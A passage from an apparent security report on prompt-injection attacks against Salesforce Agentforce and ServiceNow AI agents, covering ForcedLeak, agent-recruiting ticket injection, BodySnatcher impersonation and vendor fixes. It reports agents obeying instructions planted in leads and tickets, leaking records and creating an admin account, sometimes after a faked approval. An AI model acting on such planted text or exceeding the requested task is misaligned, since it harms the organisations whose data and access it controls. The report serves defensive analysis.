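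An allowlist entry reflects what someone knew about a domain's owner when they added it. The entry for my-salesforce-cms.com was correct until the domain's registration lapsed, after which whoever registered the domain for $5 would get the same access.

Noma pointed the domain at an Amazon-hosted server that logged every request. When the employee's browser requested the image, the email addresses appeared in the log. According to SecurityWeek, a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data went to a domain that Salesforce trusted. A company's security staff would have seen only a request for an image from a site with "salesforce" in its name.

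The list also allowed images from all of Amazon's cloud domain and from Cloudinary, an image-hosting service, a weakness that renewing domains would not have fixed. Both serve many unrelated customers, so a particular address may belong to someone untrustworthy even though the domain's owner is reputable. Noma did not test whether it could have used either one.

### An older problem with lapsed domains

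Lapsed domains were a known hazard long before AI agents. If a company gives up an old email domain while its staff still have outside accounts registered to addresses there, the next owner can request password resets for those accounts and receive the emails. If a website still loads a script from a lapsed domain, visitors' browsers will run whatever script the new owner puts there. The usual remedy is to keep an inventory of every domain a company's software relies on and to delete references to a domain before letting its registration expire.

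Salesforce could have avoided this mistake without any knowledge of language models, but the agent made it much more useful to an attacker. An ordinary image request reveals little to the server beyond the viewer's IP address, and an attacker seeking customer data would still have needed a way to read the database. The Agentforce agent could both read the database and write the image URL, and would do so at a stranger's request.

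The Register's *Prompt injection* (2025) traces the flaw to a "DNS misconfiguration", an error in the system that connects domain names to servers. This explains where the data went but not how the agent came to send it. EchoLeak had already combined planted text, an image address and a trusted domain three months before ForcedLeak, which Noma called "an entirely new attack surface". The main difference was that EchoLeak used a domain Microsoft still controlled.

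### Which customers the attack could have reached

According to Noma, ForcedLeak affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, particularly those whose sales or marketing staff regularly had agents process external leads. This is an upper limit, because a theft could succeed only if the agent could read the Description field and search other leads, and an employee asked it about the planted lead. Neither Noma nor Salesforce published how many customers were affected.

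Customers could not have corrected the list of image sources, because it belonged to Salesforce. A cautious customer could have kept its agents away from web leads, but would have had no particular reason to suspect the domain.

Noma's test extracted leads' email addresses, but its claims about the possible damage go well beyond that. It says that sales pipeline data, internal communications and years of customer history were also at risk, and that attackers could alter CRM records and reach connected systems. Theft of other records is a reasonable extrapolation, since an attacker could have planted instructions to retrieve anything the agent could look up for that employee. Noma did not demonstrate changing a record or accessing another system, and both would have depended on the tools a customer had given its agent.

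The Register asked Salesforce whether anyone had abused the flaw, and the company declined to answer. The domain my-salesforce-cms.com was still for sale when Noma found it, which suggests that no attacker was using it then. But an attacker could have owned it earlier, or stolen data through another trusted domain.

### From report to publication

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. Salesforce acknowledged the report on July 31 but, as is its practice, gave no date for a fix. On September 8, Salesforce began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs on its agents' output, according to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had also recovered the lapsed domain by then. Noma did not publish until September 25, so readers of its post could not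 repeat the attack as described.

Salesforce said in the same short statement to several news outlets that it was aware of the vulnerability and had released patches that stopped agents' output from going to untrusted URLs. It called the security landscape for prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". The statement did not mention the lapsed domain.

### The severity score and the missing CVE

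Most news reports listed ForcedLeak's CVSS score as 9.4, which counts as critical. Sasi Levi, who led the research at Noma, told The Register that the firm had calculated the score using CVSS version 4.0. Hackread reported that the score was initially 9.1 and later rose to 9.4, but gave no reason for the change.

Noma sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from a high severity score for ForcedLeak. The score may still be right, but it is hard to check because Noma's post gives only the total. Readers can't tell whether Noma counted changes to CRM records, which it thought possible but did not demonstrate. The published record for the SharePoint form flaw in Copilot Studio, by contrast, shows the components behind its score of 7.5.

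ForcedLeak has no CVE. Levi said it did not need one because it was unrelated to a software upgrade. CVE numbers are most useful when customers have to install a new version and need to know which one, whereas Salesforce made its changes on its own servers. EchoLeak has a CVE, however, even though Microsoft also fixed it on its own servers.

A search for Agentforce in CVE databases returns INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64320* (2025), but that entry describes a prompt injection flaw in a different product, the Agentforce Vibes Extension, in versions before 3.2.0.

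ForcedLeak had no CVE, so customers had to rely on the news, Noma, or Salesforce's own notices. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* has no entry for ForcedLeak between its notices of August 28 and October 2, 2025, though Salesforce did issue an alert about Trusted URLs that September. Administrators who later wanted to know whether their company had been exposed, and for how long, had no numbered public record to look up.

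### How Trusted URLs works

Before ForcedLeak, Salesforce administrators already used the Trusted URLs feature to add domains to the content security policy for their company's pages. In September 2025, Salesforce extended it to text that agents write. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an administrator had to approve every external address that an agent generated or called, either on the Trusted URLs list or through the agent's instructions. Salesforce's standard addresses were allowed by default.

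PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how the control works in the Agentforce chat window. When an agent's answer appears, the software replaces every address that is not on the list with a fixed placeholder. An image from an attacker's server then has no address for the browser to request. The software also removes links and the addresses inside more complicated web markup, whereas the old image rules had no effect on a link that an employee might click.

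The control compares an address with a list instead of relying on a model's judgement, as a prompt injection filter does, so it gives the same result however the attacker phrased the instructions.

Salesforce made Trusted URLs enforcement mandatory, although some news reports told customers to apply patches to enforce it, as though it were optional. Customers had to add the outside sites that their agents legitimately used, such as a feedback form or a supplier's documentation, to their Trusted URLs list, because links to those sites would otherwise stop working. Noma's advice to act immediately "to avoid disruption" refers to this step.

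The change also left customers with their own list of trusted URLs to maintain. According to its developer documentation, Salesforce identifies a trusted URL by its domain name and lets administrators cover many addresses with a wildcard. The software still cannot detect whether a domain has changed hands. If a company approves a small survey firm's website, the firm later closes, and nobody removes the entry, the domain's next owner will be in the position Noma was in, though only for that company. TechNadu reports that an approved address is allowed throughout the company's Salesforce environment, not only for its agents.

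PromptArmor, which assesses the AI features of other companies' software, advises against wildcards that cover sites where the public can post content. It also recommends blocking images from any approved domain that does not need to supply them. Both precautions limit what an attacker can do with a carelessly approved domain, but a customer may have to accept some risk to get any use from the product. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, which covers a later product, uses Google Docs as its example of a site to approve. Employees need links to their own documents there, but anyone else can publish a document on the same domain.

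### What Salesforce left in place

On August 14, Salesforce also began requiring human confirmation before two standard Agentforce actions could update a customer's contact details. On August 25, it extended the requirement to eight more actions, including those that cancel an order, open a support case and reset a password. Salesforce said it did this to reduce the risk from prompt injection, and recommended that customers require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves. It did not connect these changes with Noma's report, and they would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent in that attack only read records and displayed an answer.

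| Change by Salesforce | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation for more standard actions (August 14 and 25) | Changes that planted text requests and the user declines | Reading records and displaying them |
| Recovery of the lapsed domain (by September 8) | The exact route that Noma used | Any other destination the image policy allowed |
| Enforcement of Trusted URLs (September 8) | Links and images in an agent's answer that point to unapproved domains | Data leaving through an approved domain, or through a tool such as email |

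None of these changes stops an agent from reading a lead's description as possible instructions. Salesforce's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, described Trusted URLs as a control for use "after a successful prompt injection", so the company evidently expected some injections to succeed. Salesforce says in an undated paper on its language model safeguards that there is "no certain method to prevent such attacks" because of how these models work. It also offers customers a prompt injection filter, but PromptArmor found that the filter was still in beta, under terms that appeared to let Salesforce train AI on the customer's data.

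An attacker could therefore still plant instructions in a lead after September 8. The instructions could influence which tools the agent used, or might make it give a salesperson a false account of a prospect, which would need no outside address. PromptArmor points out that removing addresses from answers does not control tool calls, which need other defenses such as human confirmation.

Noma told customers to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions or formatting. This was sensible, because a planted lead can sit in the system for months before someone asks about it. It was also a lot of work, since a company that received Web-to-Lead's maximum of 500 leads a day would have more than 180,000 to check from one year.

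The firm also recommended strictly validating form input and cleaning data from untrusted sources. These measures work well for fields with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, but are less useful for a description field, which is supposed to contain sentences. Removing web markup from that field would have removed part of Noma's text but left the request for email addresses, which was in ordinary English. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Chrissa Constantine of the software security company Black Duck advised companies to secure the forms and other systems around an agent, so that prompt injection is harder to carry out and does less harm when it works.

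### Whether several partial defenses are enough

The day after Noma's post appeared, Willison described ForcedLeak on his blog as a classic case of his lethal trifecta. The same day, he criticised an article in *The Economist* that argued AI developers should accept that their systems are unreliable and build in redundancy. The article compared them to Victorian engineers, who could not be sure of the quality of their iron and so built bridges much stronger than they needed to be.

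Willison agreed with much of this but rejected applying it to security. An attacker, unlike the load on a bridge, will look for the 1% of cases that a defense misses. In his view, the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions: untrusted content, private data, or a way to send data out. He thought the last was generally the easiest to remove.

His objection is stronger against filters than against Trusted URLs, which is Salesforce's attempt to remove the third condition. ForcedLeak shows the value of a barrier at that point. If Salesforce had renewed one domain, the browser would have refused to load Noma's image even though the model had followed every planted instruction. But removing the third condition requires closing every route, and an agent that writes emails or calls other services has several. Zenity's SalesBleed attack also bypassed Trusted URLs from the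 same lead form, and Salesforce did not fully fix the bypass until August 18, 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026).

Customers could remove one of the other conditions themselves. Noma recommended isolating high-risk agents that process Web-to-Lead submissions. A company could give the agent that reads new leads a public price list and no access to the CRM. Planted text could still make the agent write nonsense, but it would have no customer data to reveal. It also could not tell a salesperson that a new lead was already a customer or had spoken to a colleague last week, and companies buy an agent inside their CRM largely for that kind of help.

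## ServiceNow agents that recruit each other, November 2025

Noma's advice to isolate the agent that reads web leads assumes that an agent can use only its own tools. ServiceNow's agent platform, then called Now Assist, did not guarantee this by default. On November 19, 2025, AppOmni published an attack by Aaron Costello, its chief of security research at the time, in which an agent with modest tools read a planted support ticket and recruited a more powerful agent to do what the ticket asked. An administrator had asked only for the ticket to be categorised. The attack copied the text of another ticket, which the attacker had no right to read, into the attacker's own ticket.

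### Agent discovery and its defaults

Builders can combine agents in advance by placing them in a workflow. ServiceNow also offers agent discovery, which lets an agent that can't complete a request find another agent to help, even if nobody put the two in the same workflow. For example, if an employee asks a chat assistant to categorise a ticket and attach a help article to it, the agent that categorises the ticket doesn't need a tool for attaching the article, because it can find another agent that has one.

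According to AppOmni, discovery depends on three settings, all of them on by default:

- The underlying model must support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM and Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. When an administrator deploys agents to the same chat channel, such as ServiceNow's Virtual Agent chatbot, the platform groups them into one team automatically.
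- Each agent must be marked as discoverable. The platform does this when someone publishes the agent.

AppOmni names Now LLM as the default model, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* from October 2025 lists Azure OpenAI. The discrepancy does not affect the attack.

A customer who published two agents to the same chatbot therefore met all three conditions without deciding that the agents should work together. AppOmni found that users often did not realise the platform had grouped their agents. ServiceNow's documentation did not make the consequences obvious either. *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, describes a "discoverable" agent as one that starts when a user's words match it. An administrator who read this would think of requests from employees, not from other agents.

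The AiA ReAct Engine and the Orchestrator, two components that most administrators never see, coordinate the agents. The engine manages the task, passing information between agents and delegating steps to them. When it needs an agent for a step, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. It searches only discoverable agents in the team attached to the channel where the conversation began. (Microsoft uses "orchestrator" for the part of Copilot Studio that plans all of an agent's steps.)

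This search also helps an attacker, who could describe the job in general terms and let the Orchestrator find a ServiceNow agent that could do it. In Copilot Studio, Zenity had to learn the names of its agent's tools before it could write precise instructions.

### How the text moved from one ticket to another

Costello deployed several agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He describes two, both prebuilt by ServiceNow. The "Categorize ITSM incident" agent reads and summarises an IT ticket. The "Record Management" agent can read, create and update records in any table that descends from ServiceNow's task table, including those for incidents, change requests and many other kinds of work.

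He then set up a low-privileged user who could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he created a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the description of an earlier ticket into the new one before finishing its task. ServiceNow's access control lists barred the user from reading that earlier ticket. He added that the agent could ask other agents for help.

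These demands resembled the categorising agent's own instructions, which ServiceNow's *Example AI agent* reproduces as they stood in September 2026. The agent must first retrieve the incident's details, must not proceed without them, and must never ask the user for input. The planted text added another lookup to complete before proceeding.

Nothing happened until the administrator asked the categorising agent about the new ticket. The run then used the administrator's permissions from start to finish.

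| Step | Who or what acted | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the planted ticket | The low-privileged user | The user's own |
| Asking about the ticket | The administrator | The administrator's |
| Reading the planted ticket | The categorising agent | The administrator's |
| Finding an agent that could copy the text | The ReAct Engine and the Orchestrator | The administrator's, with the choice limited to discoverable agents in the team |
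| Reading the forbidden ticket | The record management agent | The administrator's |
| Copying its description into the planted ticket | The record management agent | The administrator's |
| Reading the result | The low-privileged user | The user's own, as owner of the ticket |

This was another confused deputy. Every access check passed, but the agent had moved text from a protected record to one that the attacker could open. Designers of military computer systems recognised this problem in the 1970s. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, a program that has read secret data may not write to a less secret file. A help desk could hardly work under this rule, because support staff constantly write in tickets that requesters can read.

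The stolen text never left ServiceNow, so a control like Salesforce's Trusted URLs would not have stopped the theft. The copied text overwrote the ticket's description field, including the planted instructions. An administrator who opened the ticket afterwards would have found a description of someone else's problem, which looks more like a mistake than an attack.

The attacker needed an account and the number of a ticket worth reading. ServiceNow numbers tickets in sequence, so a valid number is easy to guess, but it doesn't indicate what the ticket contains. Someone with access to the forbidden ticket also had to use an agent on the planted one. If a colleague with privileges as low as the attacker's had done so, the access control lists would have kept the record management agent out of the forbidden ticket. AppOmni does not report how often the attack succeeded.

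### A filter that was on but may not have been blocking

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout Costello's tests, but turning it on did not necessarily mean that it would block anything, so the tests do not clearly show that the filter failed.

The filter is part of a feature called Now Assist Guardian. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, it uses a language model trained on techniques such as role playing, paraphrasing and instructions to ignore other instructions. The July 2025 edition of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* says that Guardian detected and logged attempts, and that customers could also configure it to block the response. Another edition says that protection is on by default in the sense that Guardian logs attempts.

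AppOmni reports that the protection was enabled but does not specify whether Costello had turned on blocking. The filter may have failed to recognise the planted text, or it may have recognised the text, logged it and let the agent continue. In the second case, the weakness was in the setting rather than the classifier.

The text would have been hard for even a blocking filter to classify, because a support worker might also copy a description from one ticket to another when merging two reports of the same fault. ServiceNow warns that Guardian may not identify every attempt.

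### Role changes and outbound email

Costello reports two more serious results in less detail. By planting more complex text, he got an agent to assign roles, including admin, to the malicious user. The record management agent, as AppOmni describes it, could not have made this change because role assignments are not task records, so the test presumably involved an agent with broader tools.

Promoting a user to administrator is worse than copying a ticket because the access lasts. Each copying attack gets only the text that one agent run can collect, and the attacker has to wait for someone to use an agent on each planted ticket. A user with the admin role can keep reading and changing records directly until someone notices and removes the role.

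In the other variant, agents emailed the contents of records to an outside address, so the attacker didn't need to reopen the ticket to collect the data. This worked on an instance (a customer's own copy of ServiceNow) that was set up to send email.

With the email variant, an attacker might not need an account, because many help desks turn incoming emails into tickets. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* lists "Process emails for tasks" among the workflows that use the agent. However, AppOmni did not report a test that began with an outsider's email.

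### What recruitment adds to a stored instruction

AppOmni calls its attack second-order prompt injection. The name recalls second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores hostile input harmlessly and later builds a database command from it. "Second-order" there refers to the delay between storing the text and triggering it. Most attacks through an attacker-writable record would also fit that description, including ForcedLeak, in which Noma's lead sat in the CRM until an employee asked about it. Costello's attack is distinctive because one agent recruits another, which the name does not convey.

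Discovery potentially lets an attacker use the tools of every discoverable agent in the team, rather than only those of the agent that reads the planted text. ServiceNow allows up to 20 tools per agent by default, so an attacker could use as many as 200 tools in a team of ten agents by planting text in one ticket. The permissions of the person making the request still apply, but in Costello's test that person was an administrator.

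This makes it harder to review agents one at a time. A company might examine its categorising agent in March, find that it can do little harm, and approve it. If someone publishes a record management agent to the same chatbot in June, a planted ticket that reaches the categorising agent can do much more harm, even though nobody has edited that agent.

An agent with all the tools could have copied the text without recruiting another, and Zenity's theft needed only one agent. Discovery matters because it removes the protection that customers would otherwise get from keeping their agents narrow. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* advises builders to give each agent "a specific, discrete task" and the tools for that task.

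### ServiceNow's reply

Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow's security staff, who confirmed that it was intended. The company then updated its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that ServiceNow would make no other changes. Costello told reporters that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options, according to The Hacker News (2025). He considered this alarming because such settings are easy to overlook.

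The reply is accurate about the individual features. ServiceNow intended agents to find one another and to run with the permissions of the person who asks. But together, these features let a user obtain the text of a ticket that the access control lists barred that user from reading. Those lists exist to prevent this, and it is hard to imagine a customer wanting it.

Microsoft had changed its service after Zenity's report, even though the agent's loose settings had contributed to that theft. ServiceNow instead left the work to its customers, with a warning in the documentation that helps only companies whose administrators read it and act on it. A change to the service would have reached every company that used discovery. ServiceNow did patch a separate impersonation flaw that came out of the same research, as CyberScoop later reported.

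ServiceNow's advice on risky tools is also rather vague about the danger. In September 2025, a ServiceNow employee, Victor Chen, announced new access settings for agents and recommended supervised execution for those that can take sensitive or critical actions. ServiceNow repeated the recommendation a year later in its instructions for adding tools. Both times, it gave the reason that an agent may not execute "as expected". That could describe an attack or an ordinary malfunction, and neither passage mentions that the author of a ticket could cause the problem or that other agents on its team could make it worse.

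### Who let the record tools run without approval

According to AppOmni, the attack succeeds only if the agents' tools run fully autonomously. This adds a fourth setting to the three that control discovery. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, from July 2025, defines a supervised tool as one that requires input from a person while it runs, and an autonomous tool as one that does not.

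AppOmni doesn't say how ServiceNow had configured the record management agent's tools, or whether Costello changed their settings. It attributes the attack to controllable configurations, "such as tool setup options and channel-specific defaults", which could be ServiceNow's original settings or ones Costello changed.

ServiceNow's developer document *AiAgent* lists the database fields that define an agent. Each tool's execution mode defaults to "copilot", the supervised setting, with "autopilot" as the alternative. But the document's sample agent has all three of its tools on autopilot, including one that writes to the database, so a developer who copies the sample would lose the safer default.

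ServiceNow may not have used the default for new tools in an agent that it built itself. According to the company's August 2026 description, the record management agent shows the user a record, then updates it or creates a new one "if the user approves". The description does not list an execution mode. If the approval step is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model might have skipped it after reading the planted text, much as Tenable's travel agent skipped its identity check. If the software enforces the step, Costello must have turned it off. ServiceNow may also have revised the agent in the nine months between his post and the description.

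The default settings allowed the agents to find each other, but AppOmni has not shown that those settings also allowed the record management agent to act without asking for approval. Costello also chose to deploy both agents to the same channel. TechRadar's statement that the attack works if Now Assist is "left in default setup" goes beyond this evidence.

### What AppOmni's remedies would have stopped

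Supervised execution would have given the administrator two chances to stop the theft. After asking about one ticket, the administrator would have had to approve reading a second ticket and overwriting the first ticket's description. Refusing either step would have kept the second ticket's text from the attacker.

Supervision works only if the administrator notices that something is wrong. AppOmni recommends it for any tool that can create, read, update or delete records or send email, which covers most of what a help-desk agent does. A support worker who handles 60 tickets a day, each requiring two approvals, would see 120 requests a day, nearly all legitimate. A company could reduce that number by letting an agent change a ticket's category on its own and requiring approval only for free-text fields, other people's tickets, roles and email. An attacker could still exploit whatever the company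 exempted.

Separate teams would have kept the categorising agent from finding the record management agent. The planted text might still have led to a wrong category or a misleading summary, but the theft would have failed unless another agent in the categorising agent's team could copy records. This protection works without anyone watching the run, but an administrator has to undo the automatic grouping and check each new agent before adding it to a team. Employees also can no longer ask for a category and a record update in one request and expect the agents to divide the work.

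AppOmni also gives advice about the override property, which could cancel supervision. It says that if an administrator turns the property on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously, including the supervised ones. ServiceNow describes the effect in terms of whole workflows. Both say the property is off by default, so turning it off helps only a company that has turned it on. Leaving it off would not have stopped Costello if the record tools were already autonomous.

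Monitoring could have revealed the attack by comparing the request with the actions that followed. A request to categorise one ticket gives an agent no reason to have another agent read a second ticket. ServiceNow stores the data needed for this comparison in tables of agents' messages, plans and tool runs, and keeps the tool runs for 13 months. But a monitor that only raises an alert may do so after the attacker has read the copied text. To prevent the theft, it would have to stop the tool call before it ran. AppOmni sells a monitoring product, AgentGuard, which it launched on the day it published the attack.

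Costello's attack needed only one planted ticket and one run, so it would not have triggered ServiceNow's alarm for runaway agents. The alarm is useful against agents stuck in a loop. According to ServiceNow's October 2025 reference, it goes off when at least 25 records have each set off an unusual number of runs, and by default it only issues a warning.

### ServiceNow's changes since the disclosure

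ServiceNow has since limited what an agent can do with an administrator's permissions. *Define security controls for an AI agent*, from March 2026, requires role masking for agents that run as the user who invokes them. Administrators can override this requirement, but ServiceNow advises against it.

ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that the builder lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent runs with only the listed roles that the person who asks also holds. If an administrator has 15 roles and the list contains two of them, the agent gets those two. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, one reason for this limit is that highly privileged people may start agents that should not have high privileges, which closely matches Costello's scenario.

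Role masking would have prevented an agent from using the administrator's privileges to grant the admin role, provided the builder left the roles needed for this off the list. It might not have prevented the copied ticket. ServiceNow lists two data access roles for the record management agent, one specific to that agent and "itil", the standard role for IT support staff. The itil role normally allows reading and editing incident tickets, so an agent limited to it could probably still copy text between them. An agent masked this way has the privileges of a support worker, which are still greater than those of the person who wrote the planted ticket.

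The filter's default may have changed too, but ServiceNow's documentation contradicts itself. The March 2026 edition of *Configure prompt injection attack protection* gives "block and log" as the default action, except for platform and custom skills, which customers configure themselves. The company's overview of Guardian, also dated March 2026, says the filter logs attempts by default and advises customers to review the logs before turning on blocking. An administrator would have to check the setting to know which applies.

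ServiceNow also tightened the rules on who may start an agent. On instances activated on its Australia release or later, nobody can run an agent until an administrator has set up an access rule for it. Customers who upgrade from an earlier release keep the more permissive default unless they opt in to the new one. The stricter default would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to start both agents.

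None of these changes affects the automatic grouping of agents or their discoverable status. In September 2026, builders still chose whether to use supervised execution for each tool.

ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* lists dozens of AI features that the company began to turn on automatically in January 2026, including the general AI agents feature. For existing customers who upgrade, a feature also turns on if they have installed the product and have never turned the feature on or changed its roles. The record management agent is not on the list, so customers still have to deploy it, but other agents may now already be running when they do.

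## The ServiceNow impersonation flaw, January 2026

The record management agent that copied a ticket in AppOmni's November test was also used in a second attack, which needed no planted text. In January 2026, AppOmni published BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), a flaw that let someone without a ServiceNow account pose as any employee by supplying that employee's email address. Aaron Costello, who had also found the ticket attack, posed as an administrator and told the agent to create a new administrator account. The agent complied because the flaw was in authentication, the process of checking who a user is, and the platform had wrongly identified him as an administrator.

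### A shared secret and an email address

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, runs "topics", which are fixed workflows for tasks such as resetting a password or ordering a laptop. A topic can do only what its developer programmed it to do. Employees can also use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, because those programs pass their messages to Virtual Agent through an interface called the Virtual Agent API.

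ServiceNow has to check that such a message comes from a genuine integration and identify the person who wrote it. The outside program presents a secret, which works like a password, to show that the integration is genuine. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person to a ServiceNow account, so that the chatbot acts with that person's permissions.

When ServiceNow extended this interface to AI agents, it added new connections in which both checks were weak. The connections used the same unchanging secret on every customer's instance, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where the connections were active. Auto-linking then required only an email address, without multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone app. Single sign-on gave no protection either, because the attacker never went through the login page.

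AppOmni judged the risk from these two weaknesses alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could have written to a company's support staff in an administrator's name and asked them to set up an account for a contractor. But any reply would have gone to an address the attacker did not control, so the deception would probably have failed as soon as the support worker asked a question.

### From impersonation to an administrator account

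ServiceNow had created the new connections to let other companies' AI agents send work to its own. The official interface for these requests required a ServiceNow account. Costello studied its code and found that it only repackaged each request and passed it to a hidden Virtual Agent topic that ran AI agents. A message sent through the Virtual Agent API could call the same topic, and that API required only the shared secret and an email address.

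Costello found that this route could run an agent outside testing even if no one had deployed it to a chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the user had permission to run it. Customers had generally believed that deployment was required. A company that had installed ServiceNow's AI agents but never deployed one could therefore still be vulnerable, whereas the ticket attack had depended on agents deployed to the same channel.

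ServiceNow supplied example agents with the software, including the record management agent, which had the same identifier on every instance. One of this agent's tools could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores users and their roles as records, so an agent with this tool could create an administrator. AppOmni's November post had described the agent as limited to task records. The broader tool may explain how an agent gave a malicious user the admin role in one of those earlier tests.

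Costello asked the agent, in a single request, to create a user and give that user the admin role. He combined the steps because he could not see the agent's replies, so he could not have looked up the new user's identifier for a second request. The agent already had the identifier from the first step. A fixed topic could have completed both steps only if a developer had foreseen that combination.

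The tool ran under supervised execution, ServiceNow's form of human confirmation, so the agent stopped before creating each record and asked for approval. Costello never saw these requests, but he waited a few seconds each time and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. He then used the ordinary forgotten-password page to set a password for the new account and logged in as an administrator.

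AppOmni had recommended this setting against the ticket attack, in which a real administrator would have given the approval. In BodySnatcher, the platform accepted the attacker's approval as the administrator's. Human confirmation is therefore reliable only if the platform correctly identifies the person confirming.

The November test did not show whether ServiceNow had set the agent's tools to run without approval. The tool that created records was supervised, but AppOmni does not say whether the tool that overwrote the ticket was.

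### The fix and who had to install it

Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30. The company replaced the shared secret, removed the record management agent and emailed its customers. AppOmni's account of the fix does not mention requiring MFA for account linking, which Costello says would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. Customers can add that requirement themselves, but they also have to make sure the linking script performs the MFA check.

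The flaw affected two components, for which AppOmni lists these versions:

| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's own entry in the CVE database, which MITRE (2026) hosts, puts the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26.

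According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts on October 30. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to upgrade both components themselves. AppOmni told cloud-hosted customers that they did not need to do anything, but some may have needed to. The CVE entry also mentions updates supplied to "hosted customers with unique configurations" and recommends that customers apply them if they have not already done so.

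ServiceNow initially posted its advisory only on a customer portal. It published the CVE on January 12, 2026, two days before Costello's post was due, and told him it had waited to give self-hosted customers time to patch, The Stack reports. ServiceNow had reserved the CVE number on October 28, eleven weeks before publishing it, although The Stack describes the CVE as "belatedly allocated".

A later flaw shows why a company might want that delay. In July 2026, the security firm Searchlight Cyber published technical details of another critical ServiceNow flaw on the day ServiceNow announced the patches. Four days later, a second firm, Defused, reported that someone was using Searchlight's attack code, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure*. SecurityWeek adds that this may have been security researchers looking for vulnerable systems.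 Self-hosted customers had 74 days to install the BodySnatcher fix before the public advisory appeared, but a customer who overlooked ServiceNow's email was unlikely to hear of the flaw from anyone else in that time.

ServiceNow said in January that it knew of no attacks using BodySnatcher. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation, and in July its list of exploited vulnerabilities contained only two ServiceNow flaws, both patched in 2024. The evidence is stronger for instances that ServiceNow hosts than for self-hosted ones, because ServiceNow can search the logs of those it hosts. Even customers who checked might have missed an attack, because the platform processed the attacker's messages under the administrator's identity.

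Costello told The Stack that before the fix, customers' hands were "quite tied" and they had to rely on the vendor. He advises companies to review new agents before deployment and to remove unused ones, which ServiceNow flags after 90 days. A review of new agents might not have caught the example agent, which ServiceNow itself had supplied. Switching that agent off would have blocked the attack as Costello performed it, but an administrator would first have had to realise that an unused agent could be dangerous. The advice is more useful for agents that customers build themselves, because ServiceNow will not remove those agents and they may have equally broad tools.

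### Two findings, two replies

CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers both BodySnatcher and the ticket attack. The two are unusually comparable because the same researcher reported both to ServiceNow in the same year, and both involved the record management agent.

| | Ticket attack, published November 2025 | BodySnatcher, published January 2026 |
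|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | An account that could open tickets, and an administrator who used an agent on the ticket | The shared secret and an administrator's email address |
| How the attacker's words reached the agent | In the description of a ticket | As a direct request |
| Who the platform thought was asking | The administrator, correctly | The administrator, wrongly |
| ServiceNow's response | Clearer documentation | A new secret, removal of the agent, patches and a CVE |

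ServiceNow treated the false identification in BodySnatcher as a defect, but it called the agent's behaviour intended in the ticket attack, where the identification was correct and the agent followed instructions in someone else's text. The distinction is understandable from an engineering standpoint. BodySnatcher broke the undisputed rule that a person must prove who they are before acting as an administrator, and ServiceNow could fix it by changing particular components. The ticket attack broke no such rule, and preventing it would have meant limiting how agents cooperate. Makers of AI coding agents have made a similar distinction. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on those agents, reports that vendors fixed two of its 15 findings and gave them CVEs, but declined to fix some others because they considered the behaviour intended.

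Vendors do not always leave prompt injection to documentation. Microsoft changed its service after Zenity's emails, and EchoLeak has a CVE. The kind of flaw may not fully explain ServiceNow's response either, because BodySnatcher was also much easier to exploit. It required no account and no action by an employee, and it gave the attacker the whole instance. ServiceNow might have responded faster to a prompt injection with those properties.

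The October fix also makes the contrast less clear. Three weeks before AppOmni published the other attack, the fix removed the record management agent, which had copied the ticket in that attack. Customers therefore got somewhat more than new documentation, at least for a time, though ServiceNow's August 2026 documentation again describes a record management agent.

Conventional flaws do not always get a prompt patch and a CVE either. On June 5, 2026, ServiceNow fixed a flaw that people without accounts had used to query data in some customers' instances. The activity had begun on June 2, after ServiceNow received a similar report through its bug bounty program on April 22. The flaw had no CVE when The Hacker News (2026) reported on it. ServiceNow later attributed the activity to security researchers, according to SecurityWeek.

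### Whether "AI-driven" is a fair label

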